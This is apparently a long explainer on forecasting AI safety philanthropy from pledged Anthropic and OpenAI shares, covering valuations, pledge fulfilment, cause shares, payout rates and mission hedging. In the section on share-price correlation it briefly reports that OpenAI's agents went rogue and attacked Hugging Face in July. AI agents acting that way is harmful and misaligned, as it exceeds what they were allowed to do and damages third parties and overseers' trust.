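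An estimator also shouldn't add a premium for control. A buyer might pay extra for the right to run OpenAI, but a charity that sold that right would give up its main means of influencing how the company develops AI. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press, in a story WTOP carried, that whether the product itself serves humanity matters as much as the money. Even if he is right, an estimator can't add that benefit to a total of grants.

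### Shares that OpenAI staff give away

OpenAI's staff can't freely donate their shares, because OpenAI is a private company and controls who may own its stock. In late 2025, after staff had waited years for the chance, it opened a donation window, reportedly for current and former employees who had held their shares for at least two years.

Those gifts should be valued using OpenAI's $500 billion valuation, at which staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. The price per share is of little use to outsiders who don't know the share count. By the November 2026 round, the share price had roughly doubled, so a $1 million gift made in the window would now be nominally worth about $2.1 million if the charity hasn't sold the shares.

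The amount staff donated is not public. If, for illustration, they gave away 5% as much as they sold in October, the gifts would have totaled $330 million, more than Chuzeville's baseline for all AI safety funding in 2025. Most of the money would probably have gone into donor-advised funds.

With the listing delayed, staff who missed the window depend on OpenAI opening another. Because the wait for the last one was so long, a forecast should treat the next as a possible event with a date range rather than assume a window every year.

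### Early investors in Anthropic

Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led it, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Neither has published the number of shares he bought, and early investors may have sold some of their shares since.

FTX's 2022 purchase of Anthropic shares gives a rough minimum value for the shares sold in Anthropic's 2021 round. FTX paid $500 million for about 450 million shares, adjusted for the later stock split, or $1.11 each. At Anthropic's share price on 23 November, $1 million invested at $1.11 a share is worth about $79 million. Investors in the 2021 round almost certainly paid less per share, so their return should be higher. If nobody has sold, that round's shares are worth at least $9.8 billion in total.

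Tallinn's share of this is unknown. If he invested $10 million, his stake is worth at least $790 million, and if he invested $50 million, at least $3.9 billion. Either amount would be much larger than the $51 million he granted in 2024. No pledge covers the stake, because his ether-linked commitment ended that year. Tallinn has a record of giving more than he promised, which is a reason to expect some of the stake to reach AI safety, but it doesn't show how much or when.

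Moskovitz and Tuna's stake is easier to estimate because press reports put it at around $500 million when they moved it to a nonprofit in 2025. The number of shares depends on which price that figure used:

- At the March 2025 price of $5.61, it means 89 million shares, now worth $7.8 billion.
- At the September 2025 price of $14.10, it means 35 million shares, now worth $3.1 billion.

Both are possible given the size of the 2021 round. The stake is a completed gift if the nonprofit is a charity and the couple can't take the shares back. How much of it will go to AI safety is unknown, and adding it to Coefficient Giving's budget would assume that the nonprofit will pass the money there.

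The nonprofit's tax return is the best place to look for an exact figure. A gift of this size should stand out on Schedule M of a 2025 return. If the recipient is a private foundation, the public return also lists its major donors. Public charities can generally keep donors' names out of the public copy, so a compiler may find the amount but be unable to confirm the donor.

An undisclosed stake needs its own row, with a range and the assumption behind it. For Moskovitz and Tuna, the entry would be "$3 billion to $8 billion nominal, from a reported $500 million in 2025". For Tallinn, the evidence supports only "not disclosed, at least $79 million for each $1 million invested". Entering zero would hide a stake that could be worth billions, while a single figure would imply that its value is known. Neither row should be included in a total of yearly spending.

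## Forecasting yearly AI safety spending from pledged shares

A forecast of what pledged shares will add to AI safety spending uses the same formula as the invented gift of tokens, with units and price combined into nominal value:

yearly spending = nominal value × (1 − sale discount) × fulfilment rate × cause share × payout rate

The nominal value of the Anthropic pools comes mostly from a prospectus and the share price. The fulfilment rate, cause share and payout rate depend on what a few thousand newly rich people decide to do, and there is little data on that.

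Published payout rates describe money that a charity already holds, so applying them to the full value of a new pledge overstates yearly grants. Suppose donors will eventually give $10 billion, have transferred $4 billion by 2028, and use accounts that grant 15% a year. Grants in 2028 are then $600 million, or 6% of the eventual total, so the payout rate in the formula should be 6%.

### Will the donors give what they promised?

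The best-known comparable promise is the Giving Pledge. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, reviewed its signers in 2025. Of the 22 American signers who had died, it found that eight had given away at least half of their wealth, including through their wills. Among the original 2010 signers who were still alive, it found only one couple who had done so. The think tank campaigns for stricter rules on big donors, and living signers still have time, so eight in 22 is a rough guide at best. Still, a billionaire's undated public promise is clearly worth much less than the full amount pledged.

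Slow giving can look the same as a broken pledge for decades. In Asterisk's conversation *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said the wealthy gave 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year during two earlier waves of new fortunes. A donor who gives away 1.5% a year of a fortune that grows by 7% is almost five times richer after 30 years. The donor might still fulfill the pledge in a will, but most of Anthropic's founders are around 40, and money that arrives in the 2060s doesn't belong in a forecast of 2028 spending.

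Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise part of what they earn from selling their companies, has about $12.8 billion of pledges, of which about a tenth has reached charities so far. That ratio is better read as a sign of delay than as a fulfilment rate, because most members haven't sold yet and some of their companies will fail. A pledge total can grow for years while donations stay small, and the newest pledges make up much of the total.

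There are reasons to expect better from Anthropic's founders. They were interested in giving before they became wealthy. According to KSL, Jared Kaplan, one of the seven, recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed which charitable causes do the most good. The same article quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who expects people who see AI as both perilous and promising to give with more urgency than earlier tech donors. But he also thinks that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

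The staff pledges should have a higher fulfillment rate than the founders', because an employee who backs out also loses the company's match. The rate is still below 100% because the match doesn't oblige employees to give.

An irrevocable gift removes the uncertainty about whether a pledge will be fulfilled. If the fulfilment rate for the founders' pledge is 60%, moving all the pledged shares into a charitable account would raise the expected amount for charity by two-thirds, or about $45 billion at the $83 listing price, with no new pledges. The charity would still bear the price risk until it sold the shares.

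### What share will go to AI safety?

Most of the evidence on how donors will divide pledged money among causes is indirect. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch interviews suggesting that staff money will go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism. The second category is much broader, since it includes malaria nets, cash transfers and animal welfare. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has already been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

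It's also unclear how many Anthropic employees are effective altruists. Dagens PS's Swedish article *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former staff who have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. That is equal to about 1% of the company's 5,300 current employees. They may well hold far more than 1% of the shares, because effective altruists were common among the early hires, but no public data show this.

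Other funders with similar views are a better guide, but the share they give to AI varies a lot. It was about 86% in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, roughly a third at Coefficient Giving that year, 15% at the FTX Future Fund, and between 3% and 13% at the OpenAI Foundation.

Coefficient is probably the closest match for Anthropic's donors. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run it and co-founded GiveWell. But the share Coefficient gives to AI safety can change quickly. It expects to give $2 billion in 2026, and about half of that goes to GiveWell's global health charities, which leaves at most the other half for AI safety, farm animals, housing and science combined. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told the Asterisk audience that he expects new donors to defer to groups like his for well under half of their money.

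The Public Benefit Fund's cause share should be much lower. UA.News describes $200 million for studying AI's effect on workers as the fund's first commitment. But Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic had "already committed" the $200 million when it announced the fund, and cited that commitment to argue that bolder approaches may be needed. If so, the money may come from the company's own cash. Either way, it pays for labour economics, not for preventing a catastrophe. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* says the fund could also donate to nonprofits and make direct payments to communities that automation hurts. Some of those nonprofits could be AI safety groups, so zero is too low for a central guess, but 35% would be hard to defend.

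Forecasts that count lobbying as AI safety work need even more caution, because the fund can't pay for lobbying and the staff match reportedly covers only gifts to ordinary charities.

### How fast will the money move?

Donor-advised funds are the most likely destination for staff shares, and estimates of their payout rate differ partly because they use different denominators. In 2024, American funds paid out 25% of their opening balance, which was 20% of their closing balance and 19% of their opening balance plus the year's new contributions. Berger's "around 20 percent" and Reich's 15% to 20% can therefore both fairly describe similar data.

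A forecaster can't tell from these averages how quickly a new group of accounts will pay out. Reich points out that the industry doesn't publish figures fund by fund, and that some donors empty their accounts within a few years while others leave the money there for life. Suppose half of the money in a new group of accounts pays out at 40% of the remaining balance each year and the other half is never paid out. The first-year payout is 20% of the original money, which matches the national average, but the fifth-year payout is under 3%, compared with about 8% if every account had paid out a steady 20% of its balance each year.

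Reich and Adam Nash, the chief executive of the donor-advised fund company Daffy, disagree about what kind of donors Anthropic's staff will be. Nash says that people working in AI are already giving. Reich expects busy young people to leave their shares in donor-advised funds while they work out what they care about, and notes that the charities running the funds earn fees on whatever stays in them. Nash has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but Reich has no data on this group either. The August gifts will be the first test of their predictions, if anyone can trace the grants.

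The lock-ups push most of the money into 2027 and 2028, but they end in stages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that some staff and insiders could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, with further releases tied to the company's results. Dario and Daniela Amodei also have cash to give in early 2027, because each sold over $280 million of shares to the underwriters.

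The timing in Chuzeville's model looks too abrupt. His base case has AI safety funding rising 16.7-fold, from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then barely changing until 2035. Donors who receive their shares over a year or more, and have never run a grant programme, seem unlikely to reach their full pace of giving within twelve months.

His estimate of how much the field can use is more helpful. He thinks organisations could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028, 4.2 times the 2025 level, out of that year's $6.84 billion target. In his projection, capacity catches up with the target in 2033, by which time about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere. Capacity reaches $14.86 billion by 2035, which requires growth of almost 50% a year for seven years. That is a demanding assumption, and nobody knows whether it will hold.

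Staffing at grantmakers gives a rough check on the forecast. With three grant investigators, Coefficient's technical AI safety team granted about $140 million in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024, and its staff thought grant quality had held up. At that rate, granting $6.84 billion a year would take about 146 investigators. One estimate from inside Coefficient is that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Larger grants would need fewer investigators per dollar, but the field would also need organisations able to take them.

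### Three cases for the Anthropic pools

The forecast year is 2028, the first full year after all the lock-ups end. The middle price is the $83 listing price, close to the $82.78 the shares touched on 24 November. At a volatility of 50% a year, there is about a two-in-three chance that the price in mid-2028 will be between $44 and $156, which the table rounds to $45 and $155.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
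|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $45 | $83 | $155 |
| Sale discount | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Fulfilment, founders | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Fulfilment, staff and match | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Fulfilment, Public Benefit Fund | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Cause share, founders, staff and match | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Cause share, Public Benefit Fund | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Payout in 2028, founders | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Payout in 2028, staff and match | 5% | 10% | 20% |
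| Payout in 2028, Public Benefit Fund | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The payout rates are yearly shares of the money that donors will eventually give. The founders' 5% assumes that they will have transferred half of that money by 2028 and that their vehicles will grant 10% of the transferred amount each year. The staff's 10% assumes that two-thirds will have been transferred and that 15% of that will be granted each year. The fund's 1% is what it might pay if it spent little beyond dividends, and its 5% is the minimum that a private foundation would have to pay.

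The sale discount is low in the middle case because sales across all causes would total only about 128 million shares in the year. Anthropic's listing, which raised $93.5 billion after the underwriters exercised their option to buy extra shares, included almost nine times as many.

Multiplying the inputs gives these yearly amounts for AI safety, in billions of dollars:

| Pool | Low | Middle | High |
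|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 0.05 | 1.15 | 11.3 |
| Staff and match | 0.14 | 1.90 | 13.9 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| Total | 0.19 | 3.13 | 26.4 |

The high total is 136 times the low one, but this range exaggerates the uncertainty because every input would have to be at its low value, or every input at its high value, at once. The next table changes one input at a time, for all three pools, and keeps the others at their middle values to show which input matters most.

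| Input changed | Total with low value | Total with high value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout rate | $1.4 billion | $6.2 billion | 4.3 |
| Cause share | $1.3 billion | $5.6 billion | 4.3 |
| Share price | $1.7 billion | $5.8 billion | 3.4 |
| Fulfilment rate | $2.0 billion | $3.9 billion | 2.0 |
| Sale discount | $2.9 billion | $3.2 billion | 1.1 |

The payout rate and the cause share account for about two-thirds of the variance in the forecast, the share price for a quarter and fulfilment for about 8%, while the sale discount hardly matters. These figures assume that each range covers about one standard deviation on either side and that the inputs move independently. Under the same assumptions, the combined range is roughly $0.9 billion to $11 billion, calculated by adding the squares of the ranges on a logarithmic scale, the usual method for a product. The proportions depend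 on the ranges, which are judgements. Somebody who knew the donors' plans could narrow the ranges for the payout rate and the cause share a great deal, and the share price would then account for most of the variance.

The staff and match pool supplies 61% of the middle total, although it is little more than half the size of the founders' pool. Chuzeville's core result leaves it out and includes only the OpenAI Foundation and the founders. When he counts staff, he uses a conservative $10.9 billion, but the pledged and matching shares were worth about $47 billion at the price of the May funding round. However, he estimates $3.68 billion a year from a founders' pool of $78.3 billion, or 4.7% of the pool. The rate is 1% in the middle case here and 5.3% in the high case, so his base case is close to an outcome in which nearly everything goes well.

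The middle total of $3.13 billion is also what donors might want to spend. If Chuzeville is right that the field can use only $0.92 billion in 2028, much of that money will stay in accounts and won't appear in grant totals compiled in 2029. His ceiling may be too low, because it starts from a 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion. The rows in the AI safety funder bulletin add up to $566 million, and the 4.2-fold growth he expects would turn that into about $2.4 billion. Other donors will also use part of the field's capacity.

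A simpler forecast is possible for 2027 because the August gifts have already been made, so it needs no assumption about fulfilment. The gifts were worth $2.7 billion to $4.0 billion at the time. If the accounts that hold them pay out 15% in 2027 and 35% of that goes to AI safety, AI safety would receive $140 million to $210 million, before any change in the share price.

### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

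The most widely quoted forecast covers philanthropy for all causes, not just AI safety. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated that AI wealth would add about $37 billion a year to intended giving. Nan Ransohoff is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, and she calls the calculation "napkin math". She added up three pools, using the valuations of May 2026:

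- $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, which is 26% of $850 billion
- $90 billion for Anthropic's founders, from a 13% stake, a $900 billion valuation and the 80% pledge
- $60 billion for Anthropic's employees, scaled up from an older estimate

She then assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of the $370 billion each year.

The asset values were somewhat too high for that date. OpenAI's $850 billion valuation included new shares that the Foundation didn't buy, so its stake was worth $180 billion to $190 billion. The founders owned about 10% of Anthropic in June, not 13%, but the May funding round soon valued the company above her figure, so their pledge was worth $80 billion. Adding $47 billion for staff and the match gives a total of about $312 billion, or $31 billion a year. Share prices have since risen by more than enough to offset the error. In November the same three pools are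 worth about $449 billion, and the Public Benefit Fund, which didn't exist in May, adds $70 billion.

The 10% rate is a much bigger problem. Ransohoff defends it as conservative because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Those rates apply to money that donors have already given, but most of the money in her estimate was still in private hands or inside the OpenAI Foundation, which is not bound by a payout rule. Applying Reich's rate for private fortunes, 1% to 1.5%, to her $370 billion would give $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year. The two kinds of rate measure different things, so forecasting yearly spending from pledges requires both a fulfilment rate and a payout rate.

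The table uses the middle inputs from the Anthropic cases and a cause share of 100%, since the estimate covers every cause. It spreads the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment over ten years, which is faster than the Foundation is currently granting. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| Pool | Ransohoff, May 2026 | 10% of November values | Middle case for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 22 | 27 | 2.5 |
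| Anthropic founders | 9 | 11 | 3.3 |
| Anthropic staff and match | 6 | 7 | 5.4 |
| Public Benefit Fund | not counted | 7 | 1.6 |
| Total | 37 | 52 | 12.8 |

About $13 billion a year would still be more than the Gates Foundation spends. Most of the gap between $13 billion and $37 billion comes from the OpenAI Foundation. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out 5% of its assets each year. That would be about $13.5 billion at the November value, bringing the total to $24 billion. The Foundation's board could therefore add more to the forecast than all of Anthropic's founders and staff together. In Chuzeville's bull case, the Foundation supplies 57% of AI safety funding, while in his base case Anthropic's founders supply most of it.

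Ransohoff fairly cautions that the companies could stumble and that actual spending could be well below what donors intend. She also describes an upper case near $100 billion, in which valuations double and donors spend 15% a year. Her main figure describes what donors might be able to spend, but it's too high as a forecast of grants for any year before 2030.

Several other sources repeat the number, which can make it look better supported than it is. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Berger's interview figure of "roughly $40 billion a year" is essentially the same estimate. Center for Global Development's *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* starts from Ransohoff's range and discusses how to spend it. Berger told the Asterisk audience that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests.

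### When all the shares fall together

Adding the OpenAI Foundation's holding to Anthropic's pools makes the total larger but not much less volatile in percentage terms. The two holdings are worth about $270 billion and $249 billion. If each has a volatility of 50% a year and their prices are uncorrelated, the volatility of the sum is 35%. If the correlation is 0.8, it is 47%, only slightly lower than for either holding alone.

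The true correlation between the values of Anthropic and OpenAI is unknown, because OpenAI has no daily share price. Anthropic's first week of trading suggests shocks to the whole sector matter. Its shares fell 26% between the first trade on 19 November and 24 November, during a wider sell-off in technology shares. The Straits Times describes the company as a proxy for the sector, exposed to any slowdown in data-centre building. But the shares missed a rally in other AI stocks on 23 November, when Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive. Investors think Huang's support for open models, which users can download and run themselves, could hurt Anthropic. It would presumably hurt OpenAI too, so the two could fall together even while chipmakers rise.

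A lower share price can also reduce the other inputs. If Anthropic's shares fell to $45 and donors then fulfilled their pledges at the low-case rate, the middle forecast would drop from $3.1 billion to $1.1 billion. The field's longer-standing donors wouldn't make up the difference, because Jaan Tallinn also holds Anthropic shares, as does the nonprofit to which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave theirs.

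TNW argues that this is a particular problem for oversight. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient. That money came largely from a Facebook fortune, but the next wave of funding will come from shares in the companies that groups like Redwood examine. If those shares fall, TNW writes, the budget for auditing AI will shrink just as the case for auditing grows. Whether the case for auditing grows depends on why the shares fall. A serious accident could both lower share prices and strengthen the case for auditing. If the shares fall because AI has stopped improving, the risk probably falls too, and a smaller budget does less harm.

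### Mission hedging and diversifying

This last point is the basis of an argument for keeping AI shares. Mission hedging means holding assets that rise in value when the donor's cause needs money most. If AI companies do best when AI advances fastest, and fast progress is the most dangerous, a donor who holds shares in those companies will be richest when AI safety grants do the most good.

Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Each dollar in AI shares becomes $1.60 if progress is fast and $0.40 if it is slow, while a dollar in a diversified portfolio stays at $1 either way. If each dollar granted does two units of good when progress is fast and one when it is slow, the shares do 1.8 units of good on average (0.5 × 1.60 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.40 × 1) and the diversified portfolio does 1.5. Holding the shares therefore does 20% more good, although both investments have the same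 average return.

The example assumes that no other donor holds the same shares, which is far from true in AI safety. If the rest of the field would spend $8 billion a year when progress is fast and $2 billion when it is slow, because most of its money is in AI shares, and the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what others spend, then that dollar does half as much good in the fast case as in the slow one. The diversified portfolio then does 25% more good, and holding AI shares is better only if grants are inherently more than four times as useful when progress is fast. The argument for mission hedging is therefore stronger for a small donor whose cause has no AI money than for Anthropic's founders.

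The hedge can also fail. The gains from fast progress could go to a competitor or to chipmakers, or a government could take control of the leading companies. If the dangerous period is short, donors may not have time to sell shares, find grantees and pay them before it ends. A funder whose budget depends on Anthropic's share price also has a conflict of interest, since it has a reason to avoid backing people who want to slow the company down.

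The usual case for diversifying out of any single share is strong. A volatility of 50% lowers the median growth rate by about 12.5 percentage points a year compared with the average, while the 16% volatility of a broad share index lowers it by about 1.3 points. At 50% volatility, Anthropic's shares would need an average return about 11 points higher than the index's to match its median growth. Grantees also benefit from stable funding, because an organisation that doubles its staff and then halves it wastes much of the money. Once a donor has transferred shares to a charity, the charity can sell them without paying tax, so diversifying costs little.

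A donor can sell enough shares to cover the next three years of promised grants and keep the rest, which protects the grantees from a crash and leaves most of the fortune in the hedge. The budget for those three years then no longer depends on the share price, so a forecaster should stop applying price risk to it.

### Should other donors give sooner?

If a great deal of money is about to arrive, a dollar from somebody else is worth more before it does. With Chuzeville's figures, AI safety funding is $0.41 billion in 2027 and the field can use $0.92 billion in 2028. If the good done by an extra dollar falls in proportion to the total, a dollar in 2027 is worth 2.2 dollars in 2028. (Using the $6.84 billion target would give 16.7, but most of that money would sit in accounts and so wouldn't crowd out other donors.)

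If the new money has only a 50% chance of arriving and funding otherwise stays at $0.41 billion, a donor who waits a year and earns 5% still does about a quarter less good than one who gives in 2027. If there is instead a 50% chance of the new money, a 25% chance of no change and a 25% chance that a crash halves existing funding, waiting does about 2% more good than giving in 2027, because a dollar given in the crash year does twice as much good. The disagreement about timing is thus mostly about how likely a crash is compared with a windfall.

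Coefficient has acted as if it expects the windfall. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected considerably more money for such work in the future, and Berger says it wants to spend faster. TNW reports that Coefficient describes the increase as a one-off surge, so forecasters shouldn't assume that Coefficient's 2026 total will continue in later years.

What a donor funds matters as much as when they give. Training grantmakers and helping organisations grow are good uses of early donations because they make later money more useful. Work that Anthropic's money is unlikely to reach, such as lobbying or criticism of the company, will stay short of funds, so donors have less reason to hurry to fund it.

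Some people argue that the holders of pledged shares should wait before giving. If OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, they say, the Foundation could have far more to give later, and a grantee offered $100 today or $10,000 in six years would choose to wait. But turning $100 into $10,000 in six years takes growth of 115% a year. The Foundation's warrant needs growth of 16.6% a year to reach its threshold, and even that is uncertain. A donor who thinks the most important decisions about AI will be made before 2030 also has little use for the money afterwards.

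### How much is Anthropic like FTX?

People who urge caution usually bring up the FTX Future Fund. In 2022 it appeared to add a large new source of money for AI safety, and people left their jobs to start organisations. The money vanished within the year, leaving more people seeking grants than before and no more money to fund them, so funders could be much pickier. Leaving a job is hard to undo, and the people who left bore most of the harm.

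The usual reply is that FTX was a fraud. Its founder gave away money that partly belonged to customers, so the bankruptcy estate could reclaim grants. Nobody has a similar claim on shares that Anthropic's staff have earned and given away. Anthropic also has a product that brought in $35 billion over a year, its accounts are public, and anybody holding its shares has been able to sell them on Nasdaq since November.

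The sceptics' best answer is that a young, fast-growing company can easily fail, or lose most of its value, without the fraud that made FTX's collapse surprising. Anthropic's market value is about 40 times its yearly sales, so investors have already paid for many years of growth.

If Anthropic's shares lost two-thirds of their value and nothing else changed, the middle forecast for 2028 would be about $1 billion, still two to five times what the field received in 2025. The field would lose as much as it did with FTX only if the shares became almost worthless or the donors changed their minds. The founders' pledge is revocable, so the comparison with FTX is strongest on the risk that donors don't fulfil their pledges.

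An organisation can manage much of this uncertainty by paying permanent staff from grants it has already received and planning only one-off spending, such as short contracts or equipment, around money it expects. Some Future Fund grantees had signed agreements and still didn't get their later instalments, so a budget should count even a signed grant at less than its full value if the funder keeps all its wealth in one company.
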